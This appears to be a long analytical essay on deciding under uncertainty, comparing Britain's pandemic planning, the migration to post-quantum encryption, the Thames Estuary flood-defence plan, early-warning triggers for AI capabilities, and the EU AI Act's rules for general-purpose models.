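In 2015 a traveller brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, to South Korea, where it spread through healthcare facilities. The authorities quarantined about 17,000 people. After the outbreak they added spare isolation beds and rooms with ventilators and dialysis, and organised public and private laboratories so that testing could expand quickly. In January 2020 they found and isolated carriers of the new coronavirus early. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, also expanded testing quickly and restricted travel early.

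British officials knew about the South Korean response. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, they held Exercise Alice, which simulated a MERS outbreak in England that grew from three patients to 50 cases with about 650 contacts. The participants asked how South Korea had managed its quarantine. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea, a plan to expand testing, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

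The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone. It completed neither the briefing paper nor the quarantine work, and it suspended a separate project on quarantine in East Asia to free staff for other priorities. Nobody in the department or at Public Health England considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that spread as widely as influenza.

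South Korea may simply have had more relevant recent experience, since its last serious outbreak was a coronavirus and Britain's last pandemic was a mild influenza. On this view, planners in both countries prepared for a repeat of the last event, and the South Koreans were lucky that the next one resembled it. The cases of South Korea and Taiwan can't rule this out, because both prepared after a coronavirus outbreak and then faced another coronavirus.

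Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Laboratories and isolation beds would also be useful in a severe influenza pandemic, even if they could not stop it. South Korea also prepared for far more cases than MERS had caused. David Heymann, an epidemiologist who gave expert evidence to the Inquiry, described a belief in East Asia that good outbreak control could halt a virus. British planners had assumed that it could not halt any pandemic, so they had little reason to build the capacity to try.

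### What planners could have known

People planning before 2020 had reason to focus on influenza. It had caused five pandemics between 1918 and 2010, while SARS and MERS together had killed fewer than 2,000 people. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer since 2019, still considers influenza the largest predictable threat from any pathogen. Some of the influenza work was useful in 2020. Officials had drafted an emergency bill and done some work on managing excess deaths, and Britain had a stockpile of protective equipment, though getting it to hospitals quickly was difficult.

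The 2019 Global Health Security Index, an international comparison of countries' readiness for outbreaks, also ranked Britain near the top. But Hallett finds that Britain was prepared only to carry out the 2011 strategy.

The influenza plan's worst case was also severe enough. In early 2020 the four British governments' worst case for Covid-19 had up to 80% of the population catching the virus, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*. At the fatality rates in Hallett's report, 0.67% to 1.18% of those infected, this would have meant about 360,000 to 630,000 deaths, not counting any extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. The influenza plan's worst case had more deaths than that. Doubling it out of caution would still have left planners without a system for mass testing.

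Planners could not have known which virus would come, how deadly it would be, or that people without symptoms would spread it widely, which had not happened with SARS. This kind of spread makes contact tracing harder, so a plan based on SARS might also have worked poorly. Jimmy Whitworth and Charlotte Hammer, expert witnesses on disease surveillance, said it would be unreasonable to expect full preparation for an unknown pathogen on this scale, and Hallett agrees. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, told her he knew of no Western treasury that had planned for a whole population staying at home for months.

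But Britain's planners could have known that a large coronavirus outbreak was possible. The World Health Organization put SARS and MERS on its 2017 list of diseases needing urgent research, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown disease. In 2003 the virologist Philip Mortimer had warned against assuming that another SARS outbreak would be controllable, and had asked for more laboratory capacity, contact tracers and isolation beds. A 2005 official review found that tracing, quarantine and voluntary isolation had controlled SARS abroad without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment. These documents, written before the pandemic, are better evidence of how foreseeable it was than what witnesses said in 2023.

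Some critics doubt that choosing influenza was the real mistake. The statistician Thomas House told the Science Media Centre that the claim that Britain prepared for flu and not Covid "makes little sense to me". Another scientist quoted there says the plans were just as unfit for influenza, because they ignored the possibility of holding back a wave of infection until vaccines were ready. Matt Hancock, health secretary from July 2018, called the failure to plan for prevention a significantly bigger error than the focus on influenza. He had an interest in blaming the strategy because he had inherited it, though he had also left it in place for 18 months.

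The critics are probably right about which mistake was worse, but the two were connected. British officials relied on containment for SARS but thought it hopeless for influenza, the only disease for which they planned on a large scale. If they had planned for one other disease at that scale, they would have had to consider mass contact tracing.

Britain had less than three months to correct this between the first reports from Wuhan in late December 2019 and the lockdown on 23 March 2020, and it had to build its mass testing and tracing systems from scratch. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that inadequate testing and tracing made a national lockdown more likely. It also blamed ministers for losing the whole of February, so planning was not the only failure.

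### What has changed since

The UK government added more general pandemic scenarios to its risk assessment in 2022. After Hallett's report, it announced a review of national resilience.

It also agreed to hold a national exercise, Pegasus, which ran from September to November 2025 and involved every government department and thousands of participants. The three main exercise days covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a pandemic, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th September 2025* (2025). Participants could therefore practise containing an outbreak, unlike those in Cygnus.

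Exercise Pegasus still simulated only one disease. Ministers argue in UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) that its lessons will apply to other diseases and routes of transmission. They planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026 and a full report for the following winter.

In March 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (2026) replaced the 2011 strategy. The new strategy is to build capabilities useful in several kinds of pandemic, with improvements in England due by 2030. The UK government puts the investment at about £1 billion, and its plans include larger stocks of chemicals and equipment for testing, according to its *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* (2026).

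With general capabilities, planners depend less on guessing the right disease, but someone still has to decide who will use them and when. The new strategy leaves those operational details to a separate response plan. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* describes work on that plan, which will cover routes of transmission instead of named diseases. Officials have started with respiratory pandemics, which include both influenza and Covid-19.

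## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

The people replacing today's encryption face a narrower uncertainty than Britain's pandemic planners did. They know that a large enough quantum computer would break much of that encryption and which methods would fail, and they have had official replacements since August 2024. But nobody knows when quantum computers will be able to break essential encryption, a day specialists call Q-Day, and installing the replacements everywhere takes years.

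### What a quantum computer would break

Most encrypted messages rely on a single secret key that both locks and unlocks them. Two computers that have never been in contact, such as a laptop and a bank's server, first have to agree on that key over a line that others may be tapping. They do this with public-key cryptography, in which each computer keeps one number private and shares another. Working out the private number from the public one requires solving a very hard mathematical problem. In the RSA method, the problem is to find the factors of a huge number, while elliptic-curve methods use a different problem. An ordinary computer would take far too long to solve either, but a large quantum computer could solve both with an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994.

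Public-key cryptography is used to agree on a secret key, which is known as key establishment, and to make digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the public key. Phones check signatures before installing updates, and browsers check them to confirm that a bank's website is genuine. Someone who could calculate private keys could therefore impersonate people and computers as well as read their messages. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, warns that an attacker could forge certificates and pose as a privileged user of a federal system, according to Biometric Update's *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity*.

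Encryption that uses only a shared secret key is much safer. The digital-rights group EFF points out that a phone's disk encryption should remain secure if its keys are long enough.

Attackers can record an encrypted conversation today, including the public numbers that the two computers exchanged, and store it until they have a quantum computer. They can then calculate the private numbers, reconstruct the secret key and read the conversation. Specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and no later upgrade can protect the stored copy. The threat from forged signatures begins only on Q-Day, because an attacker cannot use a forged signature to log in to a server in the past.

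### Mosca's inequality

Systems that protect long-term secrets have to change well before a quantum computer can break their encryption, as the mathematician Michele Mosca argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015). Mosca's inequality turns this into a calculation. Let *x* be the number of years data must stay secret, *y* the number of years migration to new encryption will take, and *z* the number of years until Q-Day, with *y* and *z* counted from today.

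Until migration ends, some data still travels under the old encryption. The last of it leaves *y* years from now and must stay secret for another *x* years. An attacker who stored it can read it *z* years from now. Some data therefore becomes readable too early if

$$x + y > z$$

The difference, *x* + *y* − *z*, is the number of years' worth of traffic that is exposed.

Suppose a health ministry must keep its records secret for 10 years and starts a 6-year migration in 2026. The migration ends in 2032, and the last records sent under the old encryption must stay secret until 2042. For the ministry's signatures, *x* is zero, because an attacker cannot forge them before Q-Day.

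| | Q-Day in 2035 (*z* = 9) | Q-Day in 2030 (*z* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Secret records (*x* = 10, *y* = 6) | 16 > 9: seven years of traffic exposed, from 2025 to 2032 | 16 > 4: twelve years of traffic exposed, from 2020 to 2032 |
| Signatures (*x* = 0, *y* = 6) | 6 < 9: finished three years early | 6 > 4: finished two years late |

The records are exposed in either case. To protect them all from a quantum computer that arrives in 2035, the ministry would have had to start replacing its encryption in 2019. If the computer arrives earlier, the damage will be worse, but the advice is still to start now with the most sensitive data.

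For signatures, when the ministry should begin depends on when Q-Day comes. If it comes in 2035, the ministry could wait until 2029 and still finish on time, but if it comes in 2030, the ministry should have begun in 2024, the year the official replacements came out.

Planners can only forecast *z* as a spread of probabilities over many years. They can still use the inequality, because the chance that a migration ends too late is the chance that Q-Day comes within *x* + *y* years. The ministry can also give its most sensitive systems a shorter *y* than the rest by upgrading them first.

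### What changed in March 2026

American officials first planned around 2035. A May 2022 national security memorandum set the goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by that year, according to FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. In a draft timetable of November 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes encryption standards for federal agencies, planned to deprecate common, weaker versions of RSA and elliptic curves by 2030 and disallow all versions by 2035, according to the guide *Quantum Security & PQC*. Agencies may keep using a deprecated method if they accept the risk, but they may not protect data with a disallowed one.

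Two research results in March 2026 made 2035 look late. Google announced a much faster way for a quantum computer to break elliptic curves, but did not publish the algorithm. On the same day, the company Oratomic estimated that a machine built from neutral atoms could break P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, with only about 10,000 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Cloudflare (2026), whose network carries traffic for many websites, called that number "shockingly low".

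Progress can come from better hardware, better algorithms or better error correction, and Cloudflare explains that each multiplies the effect of the others. Qubits are prone to errors, so a machine has to combine physical qubits into reliable "logical" qubits. Each logical qubit typically takes about a thousand physical qubits in superconducting machines, but Oratomic estimated three or four for neutral atoms. At that ratio, roughly 3,000 logical qubits would require 10,000 physical qubits instead of 3 million. A forecaster who tracked only the size of existing machines would have missed this change, because the requirement fell without anyone building a bigger machine.

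Some accounts overstate the fall in the estimated number of qubits needed to break encryption. Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump sets US agencies a deadline for post-quantum migration* says the number needed to break a common form of RSA fell from 20 million in 2021 to under 500,000 and then to about 10,000. But Cloudflare gives the last figure for P-256, an elliptic curve, and Google's advance also concerned elliptic curves, so the series mixes different targets and different machines. Nobody has yet shown that neutral atoms, or any rival design, can scale to the size required.

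Google also set 2029 as the target for moving its own products to the new encryption. In CyberScoop's *Google moves post-quantum encryption timeline up to 2029*, Google engineers Heather Adkins and Sophie Schmieg cite progress in hardware, error correction and estimates of the resources needed. Google prioritized authentication, which relies on signatures, over protection against harvesting. Cloudflare infers that Google is worried about a Q-Day as early as 2030. This is reasonable because, under Mosca's inequality, signatures become urgent only when Q-Day is close.

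Cloudflare then moved its own target date, which also covers authentication, to 2029. Microsoft has the same target date, according to *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026). Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* reports that Microsoft also expects to be able to build a scalable quantum computer by then. The technology chief of IBM's quantum-safety business could not rule out attacks on high-value targets that early.

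All these companies sell quantum computing, security products or both, so they may gain if customers hurry. But Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft have also committed their own engineers to meeting the earlier date, which costs more than issuing a warning.

Outsiders may not hear about the next advance. Google published a zero-knowledge proof instead of its algorithm, which lets others verify that the algorithm exists without seeing it. Oratomic deliberately left out crucial details of its method. A government that waited for a published sign of Q-Day might therefore never see one, whereas flood planners can tie decisions to measured changes in sea level.

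### New deadlines and slow progress

Governments brought their dates forward too. President Trump's executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important civilian federal systems. Two days later the White House budget office gave agencies 120 days to write plans for full migration by 2035.

NIST issued its final timetable on 27 October in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that the timetable is stricter than the draft because NIST will now deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030.

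Military and intelligence networks follow separate rules, and the National Security Agency (NSA) oversees their migration. All new commercial products for these national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO*. The June order requires the NSA's director to report to the president every year on the migration's progress until it is complete.

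| Systems | Requirement or target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New commercial products for US national security systems | Support quantum-resistant algorithms | From 2027 |
| Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft | Complete migration | 2029 |
| Critical infrastructure in the European Union | Complete migration | 2030 |
| Most important US civilian systems | New key establishment | End of 2030 |
| US federal contractors, under a rule to be proposed | Meet NIST's standards, including the new ones | End of 2030 |
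| Most important US civilian systems | New digital signatures | End of 2031 |
| Systems that follow NIST's standards | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated, then disallowed | After 2030, then after 2035 |

Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have also set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems.

NIST still allows the old methods until 2035, a date officials chose before the replacement standards or the new estimates existed. Anchoring may have helped keep it there, but replacing encryption is also slow. NIST says earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years from standard to full use, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Counting from the release of the new standards in August 2024, a similar transition would end between 2034 and 2044, so finishing by 2035 would be fast.

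Former officials disagree about the new deadlines. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the Department of Energy, told FedScoop that 2031 is "too late. Way too late." Phil Stupak, who worked on cyber policy in the Biden White House, doubted that agencies could move faster. He also expects the first quantum computers that can break encryption to do so slowly, which could delay the practical threat by years.

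Dunkin judges the deadline by when a quantum computer capable of breaking encryption might arrive, while Stupak judges it mostly by how quickly agencies can work. Both could be right, in which case some exposure is unavoidable and agencies can limit the damage mainly by choosing well which systems to upgrade first. The executive order sets the deadline for signatures a year after the one for key establishment, whereas Google puts signatures first. If Q-Day came at the end of 2030, even an agency that met both deadlines could be vulnerable to forged signatures for a year.

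Signatures may need the extra year because they are harder to replace. Cloudflare points out that after adding the new method, an operator must turn off the old one, since an attacker could otherwise push a system back to it. The operator must then replace every password and access token that the old system might have revealed. Each step depends on action by suppliers and customers. EFF expects devices with built-in certificates to be among the last to change.

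Key establishment is further along. By April 2026, more than 65% of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare used the new encryption. EFF says up to about four in ten websites support it. The share of traffic is probably higher than the share of websites because the largest platforms upgraded early.

Federal agencies had made much less progress when GAO audited 24 of them. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that none had fully carried out the three basic preparations: listing vulnerable systems, working out the funding needed and testing the new encryption. Only one had a complete list of its priority systems, and none had tested the new encryption on its own network. Eighteen said they lacked the expertise to make the lists.

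Officials at 15 agencies said it was too early to use automated tools to find vulnerable encryption, or that they were waiting for the government's cybersecurity agency to choose some, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*. Waiting for better tools can be sensible, but an agency that does not know where it uses encryption cannot estimate how long its migration will take.

FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* notes that the audit covered February 2024 to September 2025. That period ended before the June order, so agencies may have sped up since. Their plans were due on 22 October. NIST says the new deadlines "leave little margin". A lack of funding could also hold agencies back. An earlier government estimate put the cost of migrating priority systems at about $7.1 billion, and the executive order applies only as far as funding is available. Stupak told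 FedScoop that the migration won't happen without money from Congress.

Moving quickly is also risky, because the new methods have had less testing than the old ones. According to Techzine, two researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, broke one candidate, SIKE, in 62 minutes without a quantum computer. For particularly sensitive systems, NIST allows a hybrid that combines old and new encryption, so an attacker would have to break both. The hybrid requires more computing power, but it lets an organisation start early without relying entirely on the new mathematics.

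### The Year 2000 problem

Programmers who worked on the Year 2000 problem at least knew their deadline. To save memory, many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year. On 1 January 2000, those programs could treat the year as 1900 and miscalculate interest, ages or expiry dates. Nobody could bring that date forward, and most failures would show up soon after it.

EFF mentions both the Y2K bug and Q-Day but warns that the analogy is imperfect. A program repaired in December 1999 worked as well in January as one repaired years earlier, but upgrading encryption just before Q-Day would still leave years of stored messages readable.

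The research firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost of the repairs at $300 billion to $600 billion, and the US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion. Little went wrong afterwards, though some faults got through. In Sheffield, for example, a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

People still disagree about whether the spending was necessary. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of it was not. Countries such as Italy had done far less than the United States or Britain, and many small firms had done almost nothing, yet they had few serious failures. He thought organisations could have waited for most non-critical systems to fail and then repaired them. Defenders of the programme reply that the countries that did less also relied less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers had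 already repaired for other customers.

Quiggin's comparison is good evidence against checking every minor system in advance. It is much weaker evidence about banks, power grids and air traffic control, because operators in most countries had repaired their critical systems. Without a similar group that did not repair them, nobody can measure how much damage the repairs prevented.

The encryption programme will be even harder to judge afterwards. If agencies finish in 2031 and Q-Day comes in 2045, critics will be able to say the agencies rushed. If Q-Day comes in 2032, there will be little evidence of the attacks that the new encryption prevents. Failure could also be hard to see, because a government that could read its rivals' stored messages would have good reason to hide that ability.

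It is fairer to judge the spending by what officials knew when they approved it. Suppose an official in 2026 sees a one in five chance that Q-Day will come by 2035. Spending $7.1 billion would then be worthwhile if migration would prevent more than about $35 billion of harm should Q-Day come by that date. GAO says that a significant part of the $7.1 billion is for replacing systems too old to run the new encryption. If the government would have had to replace some of those systems anyway, the threshold is lower.

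## The Thames Estuary plan and decisions tied to measured triggers

London's flood planners do not know when rising seas will make the Thames Barrier inadequate. They can measure the water as it rises, though, whereas the next advance towards Q-Day may stay secret. The barrier is a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, in east London, which operators close when a very high tide or a North Sea storm would otherwise send water over the river walls upstream. In 2012 the Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defence in England, published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for the tidal river to the end of the century. Under the plan, officials put off the most expensive choices for as long as construction times allow.

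Those times are long. The present barrier followed a catastrophic flood in 1953. Officials chose the site in the late 1960s and work began in 1974 (The Greenwich Wire, 2026). The gates came into use in 1982, 29 years after the flood.

### Leaving the choice of barrier open

The defences protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years. The agency now plans around the highest of Britain's 2018 climate projections, in which the sea at Southend, at the mouth of the estuary, rises 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. It also tests its plans against other projections. The original planners considered an extreme rise of about 2.7 metres in the highest water levels.

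The agency has fixed how high the defences must be at each stage of the work, but it can change the deadlines. If the sea rises faster than expected, builders raise the defences to the same height sooner. The table compares the original deadlines with those from the first full update, in 2023.

| Work | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
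| Choose what to do about the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working, and raise downstream defences again | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes seven options for the barrier. Officials could upgrade it, or upgrade it later and meanwhile let storm water spill onto four areas of marsh. They could build a new barrier downstream at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach, with either one set of gates or two sets and locks for ships. Or they could add a second set of gates and locks to the existing barrier. The agency expects London to need a barrier with locks by 2120 whichever option officials choose, because by then the gates may have to close on a large share of high tides.

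The Environment Agency's *The Thames Estuary 2100 Environmental Report Summary* (2009) said it was "too early to make a definitive choice now" about works 60 years away. The two front-runners were improving the existing defences, which was best for the environment, and building a new barrier at Long Reach, which was best economically. By 2023 the economic advantage had largely gone, and four of the seven options had very similar balances of costs and benefits. If officials had committed to Long Reach in 2009, they would have given up the other options for an advantage that did not last.

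Keeping the options open also has a drawback, because officials need rights to land for every option until they choose one, and demand for land in the estuary is very high. They want to secure the land for a possible new barrier by 2050.

Every five years the agency checks ten indicators, including sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, barrier closures, and the number of people and properties at risk. It updates the whole plan every ten years, and can then change a deadline, revise the works or switch to a different sequence of works.

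### The method in general

Specialists call this approach dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Judith ter Maat set it out in a 2013 paper of that name, using the Rhine delta in the Netherlands as their example. The Thames plan is older than the paper but follows much the same steps. In outline:

1. Planners decide what counts as success. For central London, it means protection against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year.
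2. They compare the present arrangements with several possible futures and note where those arrangements would fall short.
3. They list actions that could close the gap, such as higher walls or a new barrier.
4. For each action, they work out the conditions in which it would stop being good enough, known as its tipping point. For a river wall, this is a water level. Each scenario then gives a date for reaching that level.
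5. They join the actions into sequences, or pathways. When one action reaches its tipping point, planners move to another that earlier choices have left available.
6. They pick a preferred pathway, start the actions it needs now, and take cheap steps to keep other pathways open.
7. They choose what to monitor and the trigger value at which each later action must begin, then revise the plan as measurements come in.

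The trigger has to come before the tipping point by at least the lead time. If the sea rises at a steady rate *r* and the work takes *L* years, the margin between the two is

$$m = r \times L$$

If the sea rises 4 mm a year, which is close to the recent rate, it will rise 12 cm during a 30-year lead time. The rise averaged 3.6 mm a year at Southend between 1990 and 2018, and 4.26 mm at Silvertown, near the barrier, according to The Insurer's *River Thames shows "clear influences of climate change"*. If the barrier would stop being adequate after another 30 cm of rise, officials could wait until the sea had risen 18 cm before committing to a replacement.

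But the margin needed depends on how fast the sea rises during construction, which may be faster than today. The sea would have to rise by about 13 mm a year on average from 2018 to reach the agency's figure of 1.15 metres by 2100. At that rate the margin needed is 38 cm, so officials with only 30 cm left would already be too late.

The agency allows for acceleration by using projections to turn its critical water levels into deadlines, which it recalculates at each review. The trigger for the barrier decision is therefore a date, 2040, rather than a tide gauge reading, though new measurements can move that date.

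### What the reviews have changed

The biggest change in the 2023 update brought the upstream works forward by 15 years, because the agency had raised both its projection of sea-level rise and its estimate of current ordinary spring tide levels. The higher projection also pointed to an earlier date for the first downstream works, but that deadline stayed at 2040 because the agency had found that the baseline level for storm tides was lower than it had thought. Deadlines can therefore depend as much on measurements of current water levels as on forecasts of sea-level rise.

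The other main change was to the decision date for the upgraded or new barrier, which the Environment Agency moved from 2050 to 2040 to allow enough time for planning and approval, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The agency still expected to need the barrier in 2070. It also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream works from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Monitoring sea level would not have revealed that the lead times in the first version of the plan were too short.

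The 2040 date may now be too late as well. In August 2026, the agency released a summary of its 15-year monitoring review. That same month, the Financial Times reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. If it took the full 30 years, officials would have to commit to it between 2020 and 2030. Caroline Douglass, who runs flood management at the agency, told the newspaper that the agency was "actively assessing options" but gave no new date.

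The agency chose 2070 because it expects the barrier to stop giving enough protection against storm tides by then, but officials are concerned that heavy use could wear it out sooner. Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long-term flood plans* described this risk after the stormy winter of 2013–14. The agency was monitoring closures and the state of the defences, but in its 2021 review it thought the 2070 deadline was unlikely to change.

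The public record gives only limited support to the new claim. The barrier was nearing its 200th closure in early 2021 and has now closed more than 221 times, according to Rosanes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*. If that count is current, the barrier has closed about four times a year since 2021. The Financial Times says officials expect 50 closures a year by 2035, which would be a very steep rise. The officials may have better evidence about wear than the number of closures.

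Fifty closures a year is also the most the agency thinks the barrier can handle on average while leaving time for maintenance. Closures vary with the weather, so it is hard to tell when the average is nearing that limit. The barrier closed 50 times in 2013–14 but more than ten times in only two other years by mid-2020, and the agency found no statistically significant upward trend. A trigger set at 50 closures in any single year would have been met in 2014, probably decades too early. Averaging over many years would avoid that false alarm but would also take years to reveal a real change.

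The agency can also delay reaching the limit. It plans to improve its tide forecasts by 2030, so that it closes the gates less often as a precaution, and to stop using the barrier against smaller river floods by 2035. Higher walls upstream would let it leave the gates open on more high tides. But Rosanes reports that some people inside the agency doubt those works are feasible, because so many landowners would have to take part.

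### How early an AI trigger must fire

Planners can use this method if they can measure something that tracks the danger, if that measure changes slowly compared with the time needed to prepare a response, and if someone with the power to act will do so when the trigger is reached. AI makes all three conditions hard to meet, and the effect of its speed is easy to calculate.

Suppose that a capability doubles every *d* months and becomes dangerous at a critical level *C*. A measure with a lead time of *L* months has to start when the capability reaches

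$$T = C \times 2^{-L/d}$$

If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a 12-month lead time, so the trigger must be set at one eighth of the critical level. The table repeats this calculation for METR's other estimates of the doubling time. The last column uses a horizon of one working month (167 hours) as an example of the critical level.

| Doubling time | Trigger for a 12-month lead time | Trigger for a 24-month lead time | Time horizon at the 12-month trigger |
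|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1/17 of critical level | 1/295 | About 10 hours |
| 4 months | 1/8 | 1/64 | About 21 hours |
| 7 months | 3/10 | 1/11 | About 51 hours |

On METR's chart, the best models already have time horizons above 16 hours, so a planner who expected them to double every 89 days should have started by now. A planner who expected doubling every four months would still be waiting for a 21-hour time horizon, which is longer than METR could reliably measure in May.

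Choosing the wrong row can leave too little time to act. If a planner assumes a doubling time of seven months and waits for the 51-hour trigger, but the true doubling time is 89 days, the planner gets five months' warning instead of twelve. If the sea rose twice as fast as flood planners expected, their 30 years would become 15, but they would hold three five-yearly reviews in that time and could speed up the work. An AI measure with a 12-month lead time would have to be reviewed every two months to be checked as often relative to its lead time.

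Measurement error also removes much of the warning time. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon spanned about 2.1 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the date when the true horizon reaches a given level is uncertain by about eight months.

Planners could set the trigger lower for safety, but they would then act on false alarms more often. If growth slowed from a four-month to a seven-month doubling time just after a trigger at one eighth of the critical level, that level would be 21 months away, and a measure that takes 12 months to prepare would be ready nine months early. The loss would be small for a team of extra safety examiners but large for an expensive building.

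Governments and firms can often do better by shortening the lead time. If a government writes the contracts, recruits the staff and passes the legislation in advance, so that a measure that would have taken 12 months takes four, its trigger can rise from one eighth of the critical level to one half. The Environment Agency does something similar when it secures land for barriers it may never build.

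A signal that tracks the danger from AI is also harder to find. On the Thames, water height is close to being the danger itself, and even there the agency may have set its deadline by the wrong limit. METR's time horizon measures success at software tasks, but the harm an AI hacker could do also depends on who can use it, its safeguards and how well its targets defend themselves. Any of these could change while the horizon stayed the same.

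### Who has to act

A clear trigger is of little use if the people who set it cannot carry out the response. The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39% by length. In London, an 1879 law lets the agency maintain a neglected flood wall and charge the owner, but elsewhere on the estuary it has no express power to force owners to do the work.

According to UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*, the plan's advisory group wrote to Thérèse Coffey, then environment secretary, to ask for long-term funding, a government review of defences that others own, and legal force for the plan in land-use decisions. Rosanes notes that nobody has worked out how to pay for a £20 billion barrier, which would cost more than the agency's published estimate of £16.2 billion for all the estuary's flood defence work to 2100.

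London's officials may still have years to settle such questions. A government whose AI measure takes 12 months to put in place would have to settle them before the trigger fired, because a law that takes three years to pass would triple the lead time. If the measured quantity doubled every four months, the trigger would then have to fire at 1/512 of the critical level. Some AI developers have set thresholds for their own models. They can act on these without a new law, but they also decide for themselves whether to keep to them.

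## The EU AI Act and rules fixed before the technology changed

The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, applies whether or not developers agree to it, unlike the thresholds they set for themselves. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Two years later the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for the most capable models. AI changed so much between the proposal and the final text that legislators had to add a new category of rules, and they have since postponed many of the original rules.

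### A law about uses

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and set strict duties for "high-risk" ones. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the current law, lists examples of high-risk uses, including software that scores exams, sorts CVs or decides who gets a loan. Other uses carried either light duties, such as telling people they were talking to a machine, or none. The draft's opening article, reproduced in a working document of the Council of the EU, lists bans, high-risk duties, transparency rules and market surveillance, but no rules for models that can do many different jobs.

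The EU AI Act was originally drafted on the assumption that every AI system has an intended purpose, which its maker knows when selling it. That is true of a program built to sort CVs, but not of a general-purpose model, which can sort CVs, teach chemistry or write malicious software, depending on what its user types.

Under the draft, a company that changed a system's intended purpose could take on the provider's duties, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021). A recruitment firm that built a CV sorter on a general-purpose model might therefore have had to answer for the model's errors, while the company that trained the model, and knew far more about it, had no duties. Nobody would have been responsible for dangers, such as a model's skill at hacking, that did not come from a listed use.

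The proposal let the Commission add uses to the high-risk list through delegated acts, which change details of a law without new legislation and take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The new uses had to fall within areas already on the list, such as employment and education, so the Commission could have added a new kind of hiring software but could not have created duties for a model with no particular use.

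OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months before the proposal. The model could translate, summarise and write simple code without being built for any of these tasks. But few people had used it, and the gap in the draft became obvious only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. National governments added provisions on general-purpose AI the next month, Parliament followed in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on the final rules in December 2023.

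In 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She now expected it in 2026, as Negele, Juijn and colleagues report in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (2025). When enforcement began in August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that "Europe anticipated this development", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Her claim is fair to the Act's final text but not to the 2021 proposal.

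### What the training threshold measures

The Act now has two levels of duty for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. Systemic risks include hacking, loss of human control, and help with biological or chemical weapons.

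The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A common approximation for the number of operations *C* is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just pass the threshold.

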